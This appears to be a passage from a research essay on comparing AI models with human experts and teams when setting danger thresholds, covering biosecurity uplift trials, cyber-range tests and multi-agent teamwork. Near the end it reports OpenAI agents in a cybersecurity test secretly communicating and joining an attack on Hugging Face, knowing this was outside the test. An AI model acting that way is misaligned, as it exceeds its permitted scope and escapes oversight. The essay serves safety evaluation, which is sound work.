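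The forecasters may also have imagined a more capable model than o3, the model that matched the best team. Someone who expected this to happen in 2032 would naturally picture a 2032 model, which would be much better than o3 at most other things. The 1.5% forecast may therefore have been too high for o3 and more accurate for the models of late 2026, which can work for hours without supervision.

### Did the forecasts change afterwards?

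A simple calculation shows what a consistent forecaster should have done. Suppose the forecaster thought there was a 5% chance that a model would match the best team by early 2026. The 0.3% estimate is then an average of two cases:

0.3% = 0.05 × 1.5% + 0.95 × r

Here r is the risk if no model matches the team, about 0.24%. Once a model had matched the team, the forecaster should have raised their estimate from the 0.3% average to 1.5%, unless the way it happened suggested that the danger was smaller than expected. The medians of a whole group don't have to fit this equation, but most individual forecasters with similar numbers should have raised their estimates sharply.

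TIME reported in 2025 that the institute planned to ask the same experts again to see whether they had done so. It doesn't appear to have published the results. The closest substitute is a later survey, reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The institute began planning the survey in August 2025, four months after o3 reached the team baseline. The survey asked 30 top forecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028.

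Their median estimate was 0.3%, the same as the earlier experts had given before anyone knew that a model could match the team. It fell to 0.2% among those who later learned that models hadn't measurably helped novices in a laboratory trial. Only a quarter of the panel had put the risk above 1%, so few could have believed the 1.5% that the earlier forecast implied. The question was also slightly broader, because it counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage as well as those that killed 100,000 people. If anything, that should have raised the estimates.

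These were mostly different people, so the comparison can't prove that anyone failed to update. The middle half of the panel also ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference, and a few dozen people drawn from such a spread could easily give a different median each time. But if the field had become convinced that the risk was five times higher because a model matched the best team, some sign of it should have appeared here. The more likely explanation is that forecasters react more strongly to an imagined breakthrough than to one that has happened without visible consequences.

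The later panel's answers to another hypothetical question support this. If a future trial found that novices succeeded five times as often with a model, the panel's median estimate would rise from 0.3% to only 0.7%. Such a trial would be direct evidence that a model helps novices in the lab, yet it would change these forecasters' estimates less than a written test score had changed the earlier experts' estimates.

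Safeguards could be another reason the later estimates stayed low. In the scenario where half of non-experts could make influenza virus, the original experts lowered their estimate from 1.25% to 0.4% if two sets of protections were in place. The first would require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The second would require developers to protect their models against attempts to bypass safety rules and to keep the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private. A forecaster who expected most of this to happen by 2028 could accept that a model had matched the best team and still put the risk near 0.3%.

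The requirement to keep weights private was already hard to meet when o3 came out. eWeek lists a VCT score of 38.6% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. R1 can't read images, so the score is presumably for the text-only questions, but it is well above the virologists' average. Companies have kept releasing weights since. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model that refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. Someone who downloads such a model can retrain it to refuse far fewer.

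## Does a model that outscores experts make its users as capable as experts?

In April 2025, o3 outscored nearly every virologist on a written test. Two months later, novices who could use o3 and other leading models began eight weeks of laboratory work. About one in twenty completed the core tasks, roughly the same share as among novices who had only the internet.

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps its users. Researchers randomly assign people to work with a model or to join a control group, give everyone the same task, and compare the groups on an outcome they chose beforehand. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may also be more skilled or more motivated.

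*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing the model alone as well as with users. Otherwise researchers can't tell whether people added anything to the model's answers or just passed them on.

The same model can help some people much more than others. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4 found tentative signs of this. Accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of ten for biologists with PhDs and by 0.25 for students, though neither gain was statistically significant. Teams may gain less, since one member may already have the knowledge the model provides.

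### Active Site's laboratory trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest trial in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. Of these, 77 could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 had only the internet. Staff gave participants goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which materials to request. They worked alone and could try each task as often as they liked.

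Three of the five tasks formed the core because together they stand in for the main steps of building a virus. The materials were harmless. Four people with models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five without them (6.6%).

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring out liquids accurately | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
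| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

A ratio above 1 means that people with models did better. Every interval includes 1, so chance could explain any of these differences. The cell-growing task came closest to a clear result, with people with models succeeding about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference.

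The result for the core tasks is based on nine successes in total. It is consistent with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the control group's actual rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The researchers chose the combined analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. Even so, the data suggest that AI helped modestly, and they make a fivefold effect on such tasks look very unlikely.

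Differences between participants mattered about as much as access to models. In the cell-growing task, access to models multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8, while participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a reasoning test had odds about 1.9 times as high.

Working alone may have mattered more than either. If each person with only the internet has a 6.6% chance of completing the core tasks, the Lorge–Solomon formula gives a 29% chance that at least one person in a group of five will complete them, even if the five never speak. Four extra people would therefore have raised the chance of success far more than the models of mid-2025 did. The models' clearest benefit was in growing the cells, but this would help such a group little, because at least one of the five could almost always do that with only the internet.

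### What forecasters expected

Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked their panel of top forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict them.

| Median forecast | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Top forecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' predictions were furthest from the actual success rates, though there were only 17 virologists and the differences between groups could be due to chance. Their main mistake was expecting almost a third of novices to succeed without any model, perhaps because people who have practised a technique for years forget how hard it was to learn.

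They were closer on how much the models would help. Their two medians imply that models would multiply success by 1.3, while the whole panel's medians imply a factor of 2.25. The combined analysis later estimated a factor of 1.3 on the core tasks, though with a wide interval.

So a developer that asks experts where to set a threshold should ask separately what novices can already do and what a model would change, because an expert can be badly wrong about one and roughly right about the other. The developer also can't correct for experts' errors by always adjusting their estimates in the same direction. In the earlier survey, most forecasters expected models to match a team of virologists on a written test years later than the models actually did, while this panel expected too much from the models in a laboratory.

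The panel's median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after members learned the trial's results, but only a minority lowered their estimates. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best, none of them virologists, started lower, at 0.18%, and ended at 0.10%.

That revision is small, given that the panel's median forecast for the group with models had been five times too high. One reason may be that the question also covered accidental releases, such as leaks from professional laboratories, which have little to do with novices using chatbots.

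The panel also predicted that 7% of novices with models would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. So it now expects a lower success rate with the models of 2030 than it had expected with those of 2025. That seems too large a correction to make after one trial with nine successes.

### On written tests, novices with models can beat experts

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, ran the study. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between having models and having only the internet. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks on a computer, usually one each.

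With models, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the figure, but 4.16 is an odds ratio.

Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% with the internet and 28% with models, while experts had averaged 22%. On SecureBio's test about human pathogens, novices went from 10% with the internet to 41% with models, compared with 31% for experts. In molecular biology, novices with models scored 25%, below the experts' 33%.

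Part of that lead may come from extra time. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, whereas Zhang and colleagues gave the novices ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Only ten people answered the written questions, so one or two unusually able novices could also have shifted the scores.

Novices using the models still scored well below what the models scored alone. On the virology test, o3 alone scored 44%. Novices who could use o3 and several other models closed a little under 60% of the gap between their unaided score and o3's. In molecular biology, the best model alone scored 49%, nearly twice what novices scored with help. Many would have done better by copying its answers. Instead, 83% tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models.

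On one long virology task, novices did no better with models (53%) than without them (58%). Everyone had received the published paper that the task was based on, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed most of the need for a model, since finding the paper would otherwise have been the hard part. They also accidentally left out part of the task's instructions, which makes the result less reliable.

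### Why the laboratory results were so different

The age of the models can't explain the gap between the two studies. Participants in both had access to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and Active Site's participants also got the newer GPT-5 partway through.

The tasks differed much more. A written question contains an expert's description of the problem, and many of these tests also list the possible answers. A novice in the lab has to notice that something has gone wrong and then describe it without the technical vocabulary. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may also not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

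Some of what they needed was also easier to show than to write down. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think the models were helping them less, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

The weakness was different in DNA assembly, where the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. People with models submitted their first requests sooner than people without them, but both groups asked for the right materials at similar rates.

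Mistakes also have worse consequences in a laboratory than on a test, where a wrong answer loses one mark. A wrong choice at the bench can waste days, and someone who fails at one core task can't make up for it by doing well at the other two. In the written study, people with models were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% confident.

The laboratory trial may have underestimated how much models could help a determined person. Participants couldn't study outside the sessions, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture of their work. But more practice might not have helped much, since participants who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

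The work may also have been easier in the trial than it would be for an attacker, because Active Site supplied the building, equipment and materials. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the 5.2% figure from that time is a poor guide to what a novice could do with a model from late 2026.

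### Why a ratio depends on the control group

Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring uplift as people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it. Anthropic used this measure in 2025 to test whether Claude Opus 4 could help people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had eight to ten people, who had up to two days to write a plan, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

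The people with Claude scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, below the threshold of 5 times for significant additional risk. But Epoch AI points out that the control group averaged 25%, so reaching the threshold would have required a score of 125%. Anthropic didn't publish the range of possible scores. If the maximum was 100%, no model could have reached the threshold, however dangerous it was.

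A ratio of 2.53 from a base of 25% means a score of about 63%, which is halfway from the control group's score to a perfect one. Described that way, the result sounds more serious than "half of the bar". Although the result was below the bar, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to the model because it could no longer rule out the need for them.

The problem gets worse as the people in the trial become more skilled, as this invented example shows.

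| People in the trial | Without the model | With the model | Gain | Ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5% | 20% | 15 points | 4 | 20 |
| Typical experts | 25% | 50% | 25 points | 2 | 4 |
| Team of experts | 50% | 80% | 30 points | 1.6 | 2 |

The team gains the most and has the lowest ratio. If 100 such teams each made one attempt, the model would add 30 successes, twice as many as it would add among 100 novices. A group that already succeeds more than 20% of the time can't reach a threshold ratio of 5, so that threshold would always miss this gain. Comparing ratios across different tasks and fields can mislead unless the control scores are similar, although Vaccaro and colleagues like the ratio partly because it allows such comparisons.

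At the other extreme, the ratio is infinite if nobody in the control group succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has given people an ability they didn't have, which calls for the closest scrutiny, but in a small trial it may be luck. If the true success rate is 6.6%, as in Active Site's control group, a control group of ten will have no successes about half the time. A single success in the other group would then produce an infinite ratio even if the model didn't help.

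### Trials with experts and teams

In an early exercise in 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, asked 12 teams of three people to plan a hypothetical biological attack. The teams with language models produced plans no more workable than those of the teams with only the internet. However, the exercise had only 12 plans to compare, and the models of that time were far weaker than today's.

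Anthropic tested people with more training in April 2026. Biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for a difficult virology task, and graders checked each procedure for 18 errors that would each guarantee failure. Anthropic reports that the 12 people who used Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors and did significantly better than six people with only the internet. Ten people who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. Nobody produced a procedure that would have worked, and the Mythos Preview group's average was well above the 1.8 errors that Anthropic would have considered notable.

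Anthropic also had the model write the procedure five times without a person, and it made 4.0 errors on average. Five attempts are too few to show that the model was better alone, but the results give no sign that the biologists improved its work. On this task, a trained user using the model seems to have been about as capable as the model alone.

In a second trial that April, ten people with similar training used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario. Graders found no plan that had both benefited greatly from the model's help and was likely to succeed. They also saw the model elaborate on users' unworkable ideas without challenging them, which an expert might notice but a novice probably wouldn't.

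*The Rice Blast Experiment Buried in Fable 5's Safety Report* (2026), a commentary, describes the newest exercise, from June 2026, in which Anthropic paired six PhD biologists with six people skilled at using language models. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were generalists. All the pairs used Claude Mythos 5 for 16 hours on a problem in protecting crops from disease.

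The generalist pairs did better overall. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model might let generalists do the work of world-leading specialists on at least some tasks, and counted it among the strongest evidence that Mythos 5 was close to its threshold for novel weapons. Graders also estimated that what the pairs produced in two days would normally take 40 to 95 working days. If the graders meant one person's working days, the pairs were 10 to 24 times as productive as usual, although nobody tested whether their designs would work.

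This is weak evidence that the model closed the gap between generalists and specialists. With three pairs on each side, the generalists would come out ahead half the time even if the two kinds of pair were equally good. No pair worked without the model, so the exercise can't show how large the original gap was. The estimate of time saved has the same problem, because the graders compared the pairs' work with what they imagined people would do unaided.

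In another exercise with Mythos 5, non-expert teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages of planning, but reviewers found critical gaps in all five teams' plans. Users' own estimates of how much a model helped are a poor substitute for a control group. In Active Site's trial, for example, participants' confidence in the models faded.

None of these studies measures what a team of experts gains from a current model. MCNAIR, which wrote the outside *Review of the CB risk determination*, urges Anthropic to scale up its evaluations with people. The co-author writing for METR thinks trials with expert teams are feasible and essential, but harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is hard to define when the work is new. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. Developers released four leading models while it ran.

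The number of people needed is another obstacle. To have a 95% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 25%, a trial needs roughly 80 results in each group. If each result comes from a team of four, the two groups together need about 640 experts. A smaller trial could still be informative if graders scored how far each team got, as Active Site did with its 22 steps, instead of recording only success or failure.

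## How do AI systems, alone and in teams, compare with human teams?

Developers struggle to recruit teams of experts for a trial, but contests attract teams anyway. An AI system can attempt a contest's problems, and its results can be compared with the human scores the organisers already have.

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is the top programming contest for university students. Teams of three share one computer for five hours and write programs that must pass hidden tests. At the 2025 final, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025).

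The system therefore beat the best of many interacting teams on problems with checkable answers, where human groups tend to do relatively well. But the contest rules cause some process loss, because only one member of a team can type at a time, whereas a software company would give each member a computer. The contestants were also students, so the result doesn't show how the system would compare with a team of experienced professionals.

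### A contest in which people could use AI too

*AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-day contest in October 2025 in which 29 teams (80 people) predicted things like hospital readmissions, insurance fraud and the shelf life of food. The contest had 17 challenges from six industries. Teams could have up to four members, make up to 100 submissions per challenge and use any AI tools they liked. Afterwards, the organisers ran AI systems on the same challenges without human help and worked out where each would have placed.

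| Entrant | Overall score | Place among 29 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Best human team, with AI tools | 0.860 | 1st |
| MorphMind, an AI data-analysis agent | 0.510 | 9th |
| Claude Code, an AI coding agent | 0.458 | 10th |
| GPT-5.5, one program per challenge | 0.415 | 11th |
| GPT-4o, one program per challenge | 0.183 | 14th |
| Median human team, with AI tools | 0.156 | 15th |

MorphMind's ninth place overstates how well it did on individual challenges. On each challenge, the best entrant scored 1, the others scored less according to their rank, and teams that submitted nothing scored 0. MorphMind's average was about what an entrant would get by finishing exactly in the middle of the ranking on every challenge, which is slightly over 0.5. The median team's score was only 0.156, so many teams must have skipped most of the challenges. A team that finished in the middle on a third of them and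 skipped the rest would score about 0.17. MorphMind was therefore roughly as good as a typical team that attempted a given challenge, and it gained many places by attempting all 17.

The time limit put the AI agents at a disadvantage. They had ten minutes per challenge, less than three hours in total, while the teams had ten days. The organisers had also designed the data so that standard methods would do badly without knowledge of the industry. With more time, an agent might have noticed that these methods were doing badly, though the teams' reports suggest that more time wouldn't always have helped. Several teams started with fully autonomous agents and gave up on them, and some found that the complicated methods their AI tools proposed lowered their scores.

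Luo and colleagues conclude that people and AI together do better than either alone. The contest is only weak evidence that they do better than AI alone, because the best teams had far more time than the AI systems they beat. No group of teams had to work without AI, so the contest doesn't show how well people would have done alone.

For the same reason, a contest like this can't provide a human baseline for a danger threshold. If the human teams use the latest models, their scores rise whenever the models improve, so a model could become much more dangerous without ever outscoring them.

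### Networks rated in expert hours

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated computer networks called cyber ranges and has models attack them without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network of about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that an expert would need roughly 20 hours, but AISI doesn't compare models with a human team on this range.

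AISI also uses hours to rate a larger set of short tasks, each of which tests a specific skill, such as working out what a program does. It timed human experts on over a third of these tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. From a model's results it calculates a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a given reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, as it reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

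Models soon became too good for this measure. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. AISI can't tell how much longer a task would have to be before these models started to fail. It also has few human timings for these six tasks, so their lengths are mostly estimates.

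Progress on the ranges has been just as fast. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 9.8 with the same number of tokens. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. A later version finished it in six of ten attempts and solved Cooling Tower, AISI's other range at the time, in three of ten.

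AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of about $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

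These models had their cyber safeguards switched off, and nobody was defending the network. A set-up error also gave them more initial access than AISI intended, as if an attacker had already gained a foothold. Real targets can be harder. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware without planted flaws, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the top tier. The model did find and exploit several previously unknown flaws in widely used software.

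### What an hours rating hides about teams

An estimate of how many hours a task would take an expert depends on which expert is assumed. AISI has put The Last Ones at 14 hours in one publication and 20 in others. If the length of task that models can manage doubles every 4.7 months, that difference equals about two and a half months of progress. The estimate also leaves out the chance that the expert would fail, which matters because many experts might never finish a hard attack, however long they had.

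It's even harder to work out what a team could do. Suppose that two attacks would each take one expert 20 hours. The first is a search for a flaw in 40 programs, at half an hour each, which four people could split up and finish in five hours. The second is a series of 40 half-hour steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before. Four people would take nearly as long as one, unless they had different skills. Both attacks have the same rating, but a team would be much faster only on the first.

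The Last Ones is closer to the chain. Its steps average a little under 40 minutes but vary a lot in length. In the study that estimated 14 hours, the best run completed 22 of the 32 steps, which corresponded to only about six hours of expert work. The steps near the end are therefore much longer than those at the start, and the later steps may be where extra people would help.

A long attack may also require one person who understands websites, another who can take programs apart and a third who knows cryptography. A model that finishes the attack has shown a range of skills that people usually get by working in teams, but a rating in hours of one person's time doesn't measure that range.

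Hours ratings are also far below the team comparison in Meta's framework, which concerns flaws that would take expert teams at least a month to find. For a team of five, a month is about 800 hours of work, or 40 times the rating of The Last Ones. AISI could compare models with teams by inviting a few professional security teams to attack Zero Energy under the same conditions as the models. If a team of four needed two days, the test would take only 64 hours of labour per team.

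### The HAWK case

HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which prove that a message or program comes from its stated source. Nobody had yet deployed HAWK, which was designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. According to PostQuantum.com, HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic's report.

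Public review of this kind works like a pooled score, because it succeeds if any one reviewer finds the weakness. The model and the researcher found a weakness that none of the reviewers had found, which on this problem is a higher bar than beating any single team. The designers' quick withdrawal is good evidence that the attack was real.

But this was one problem, and people heard about it because the attack worked. Suppose a model examines 20 proposed standards and breaks one that human reviewers had missed, while the reviewers break five that the model can't. An announcement of the model's success would look just as impressive, even though the reviewers did better overall. A fair comparison would require choosing the standards in advance and reporting the failures too.

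Comparing the model's 60 hours with the reviewers' two years also exaggerates the model's advantage, because reviewers have other jobs and other candidates to examine. If 20 reviewers spent ten hours each on HAWK, their time was worth $40,000 at $200 an hour, less than half the cost of the AI work. If 50 reviewers spent 100 hours each, it was worth $1 million, ten times the cost of the AI work. Without knowing how long the reviewers actually spent, you can't say whether they or the model were more efficient.

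The model also didn't work alone. A researcher may have chosen a promising target, dropped bad ideas early or noticed that a strange result was important. The case doesn't show how much the result depended on this help, or whether someone with no training in cryptography could have got the same result using the model.

A model that usually does worse than a good team could still be dangerous if it outperforms the whole field on rare occasions, because an attacker needs only one flaw in a widely used system. An average score would hide these rare successes, which can matter a great deal for a danger threshold.

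The cost suggests that the AI side was itself something like a team, with many copies of Mythos Preview running at once. The work cost $100,000 for 60 hours, or nearly $1,700 an hour, while GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy cost about $10 an hour. The difference between the two models' prices can hardly explain a gap of more than 150 times.

### Many separate attempts

The simplest way to use many copies of a model is to run them separately and keep any successful result. The Lorge–Solomon formula suits this case better than it suits human teams. Each run on a cyber range starts from the same position with the same model, so one run's failure doesn't make the next more likely to fail.

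GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 30%, it has an 83% chance of finishing at least once in five attempts. The later version of Mythos Preview, at its 60% rate, would have a 94% chance in three attempts. These figures are rough, because three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

Extra attempts can be very cheap. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. Someone could run V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one run of Opus 4.6. The extra runs only help if the model has some chance of success, and V4-Pro made less progress on The Last Ones than the other models AISI compared it with. On short tasks that V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 could both do reliably, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

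At a real company, a failed attack may set off an alarm and lead defenders to change passwords or disconnect machines, making the next attempt harder. AISI's ranges have had no active defenders, so they can't show how much this would reduce the benefit of repeated attempts.

### Agents that talk to each other

Agents can also discuss a problem and agree on an answer, as a human team would. Pappu, El and colleagues (*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, 2026) put models in groups of four, gave them four rounds of discussion and took the majority's final answer. Each group answered 100 questions from each of five standard tests. The models were a mix of strong and weak ones, none newer than Claude Opus 4.5.

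| Test | Team | Best model alone | Team told which model to trust | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 86% | 86.5% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 76% | 78% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 51% | 52% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 63% | 73.5% | 75% | 79% |

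In a study by Pappu and colleagues, AI teams did clearly worse than their best single model only in mathematics. On four other tests they were at most two points behind, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 questions. This resembles the usual result for human groups. The paper says the teams fell short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%, but those percentages compare the teams with the four models' pooled score, which no single model reached.

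When the researchers told the team of models which member was strongest on each question, the team beat the best single model on four of the five tests. But the researchers could identify the strongest member only by checking the models' answers against the correct ones, which an attacker with a new problem wouldn't have. The result does show that the models had useful knowledge between them that the team often failed to use.

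The discussions suggest why. In a second set of experiments, teams of smaller models ranked items for surviving a disaster, much like the plane-crash exercise that Romanian students did. One model had the experts' reasoning about every item. Even when the others knew this, they tended to propose a compromise between its ranking and their own. On a task about surviving on the Moon, the team's error was about 80% higher than the informed model's, whether or not the team knew which model was informed. Teams that compromised more did worse, and so did larger teams. But compromising also meant that a model the researchers had told to sabotage the ranking did little damage.

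Pappu and colleagues contrast this with older studies in which human teams matched an expert once they knew who the expert was. However, the AI teams in their own study used much weaker models than today's and could only talk. They couldn't split a project into parts, run code or test an idea, which is how human teams gain most on long projects.

### Are newer models good teammates?

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, November 2026) tests newer models on the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark. The benchmark measures how well one model behaves as a member of a team, so its scores don't show how much a team of models can achieve. Each of its 240 tasks puts the model in a small team where a scripted teammate causes a problem, for example by hiding a mistake or insisting on a bad deal. A task counts only if the model can solve it alone.

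The best of 18 models, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 82.2 out of 100. GPT-6 Astra scored 76.5, but 97.9 when its teammates caused no trouble. The leading models almost always refused unsafe shortcuts, but they gave way to pushy teammates and reached the best deal for the team in only 14% of conflicts. When a weaker model had started a task and cheated, they completed it properly 81% of the time, compared with 97% when they started it themselves.

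Wu and colleagues compared models with people on six tasks whose original sources reported how people had done in similar situations, because people given the benchmark itself would know that a difficult teammate was part of a test. On three of these tasks, every model that could do the task alone succeeded every time, which was better than the people did. In another, where a team combines clues to decide who caused a car crash, every leading model chose the right driver, compared with 93% of the human groups. But when a teammate became upset and went quiet, the models chose the right driver in only 20% of runs.

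In a separate comparison, 13 pairs of people negotiated, and one pair (8%) found the deal that was best for both sides together. The leading models found it in 24% of runs. This is weak evidence that the models are better, because even if people found the best deal 24% of the time, there would be about a one in seven chance that at most one of 13 pairs found it. The people were also bargaining for their own points, whereas the models' goal was the best joint result.

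So current models work well together when nothing goes wrong, and a group of copies that one attacker controls may have few of the conflicts that the benchmark creates. Mistakes are a bigger problem than conflicts for such a group, since one agent's errors can remain after another takes over.

Agents can also form a team without anyone planning it. Wu and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate and joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, even though they recognised that this was outside the test. METR attributed their participation partly to a general inclination to help their "peers". A developer that wants to test agents individually therefore has to make sure they are isolated.

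### Testing at the attacker's budget

Testing one agent once can badly understate a dangerous capability, especially in cybersecurity. Suppose an attack would take an expert 20 hours at $200 an hour, or $4,000 in total, and a model succeeds in 5% of its runs at $85 each. For $4,000, an attacker could run the model 47 times and would have a 91% chance of at least one success. Yet a developer that tested the model ten times would have a 60% chance of seeing no successes.

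A low token limit for each run can hide just as much capability. On AISI's ranges, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Raising it required no special skill from the person running the model.

The evidence that conversation between agents adds much is weaker. Wu and colleagues credit teams of agents with designing antibody fragments and proposing a solution to a famous problem in mathematics, but these successes don't show what one agent could have done with the same computing budget. In Pappu's experiments, a discussion among four models did only about as well as the best model alone. But discussion beat a simple majority vote by 28% to 14% on Humanity's Last Exam, so how agents combine their answers matters.

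Comparing AI systems at equal token counts is unfair when their token prices differ. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from spring 2026, found that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview performed about equally well on cyber tests with the same number of tokens, but GPT-5.5 was four to five times cheaper per token. It would probably have done better than Mythos Preview at equal cost.

A better approach is to set a budget of money and days that an attacker could plausibly spend, and let the AI systems and the human team each use it as they like. With $10,000 and a week, a developer could try one very long run, a hundred separate runs or a team of agents, and count whichever did best. The same money would pay four experts at $200 an hour for about 12 hours each. The developer should report elapsed time as well as cost, because running 100 copies at once costs about the same as running them one after another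 but may finish before the defenders notice.

Success is obvious in an attack on a network, so any success among the hundred runs should count. A laboratory plan could take weeks to test, so the agents and the human team should each have to choose one plan to submit.

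## How can a model be compared with a whole research staff?

A budget of money and days is enough to compare AI agents with a team of four security experts, but not for Anthropic's threshold on automated AI research, where the human baseline is every research scientist and research engineer in the company. The baseline is an organisation because the danger comes from how fast the organisation does research. Anthropic worries that faster research could make all the other threats in its policy develop very quickly.

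An ordinary uplift trial would need two similar companies with the same computing power, only one of which could use the model. A year of work would produce one result, which a single lucky discovery at either company could decide. Splitting one company in half wouldn't work well either, since the halves would learn from each other and one half would have to give up its tools.

METR ran into a small version of this problem in its trials of how much AI speeds up software developers. It reported in February 2026 that the trial was missing the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, and probably the most enthusiastic AI users. So the measured effect was probably too low. The same would happen at an AI company, because the people who gain most from a model would be the least willing to work without it.

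### Replacing everyone

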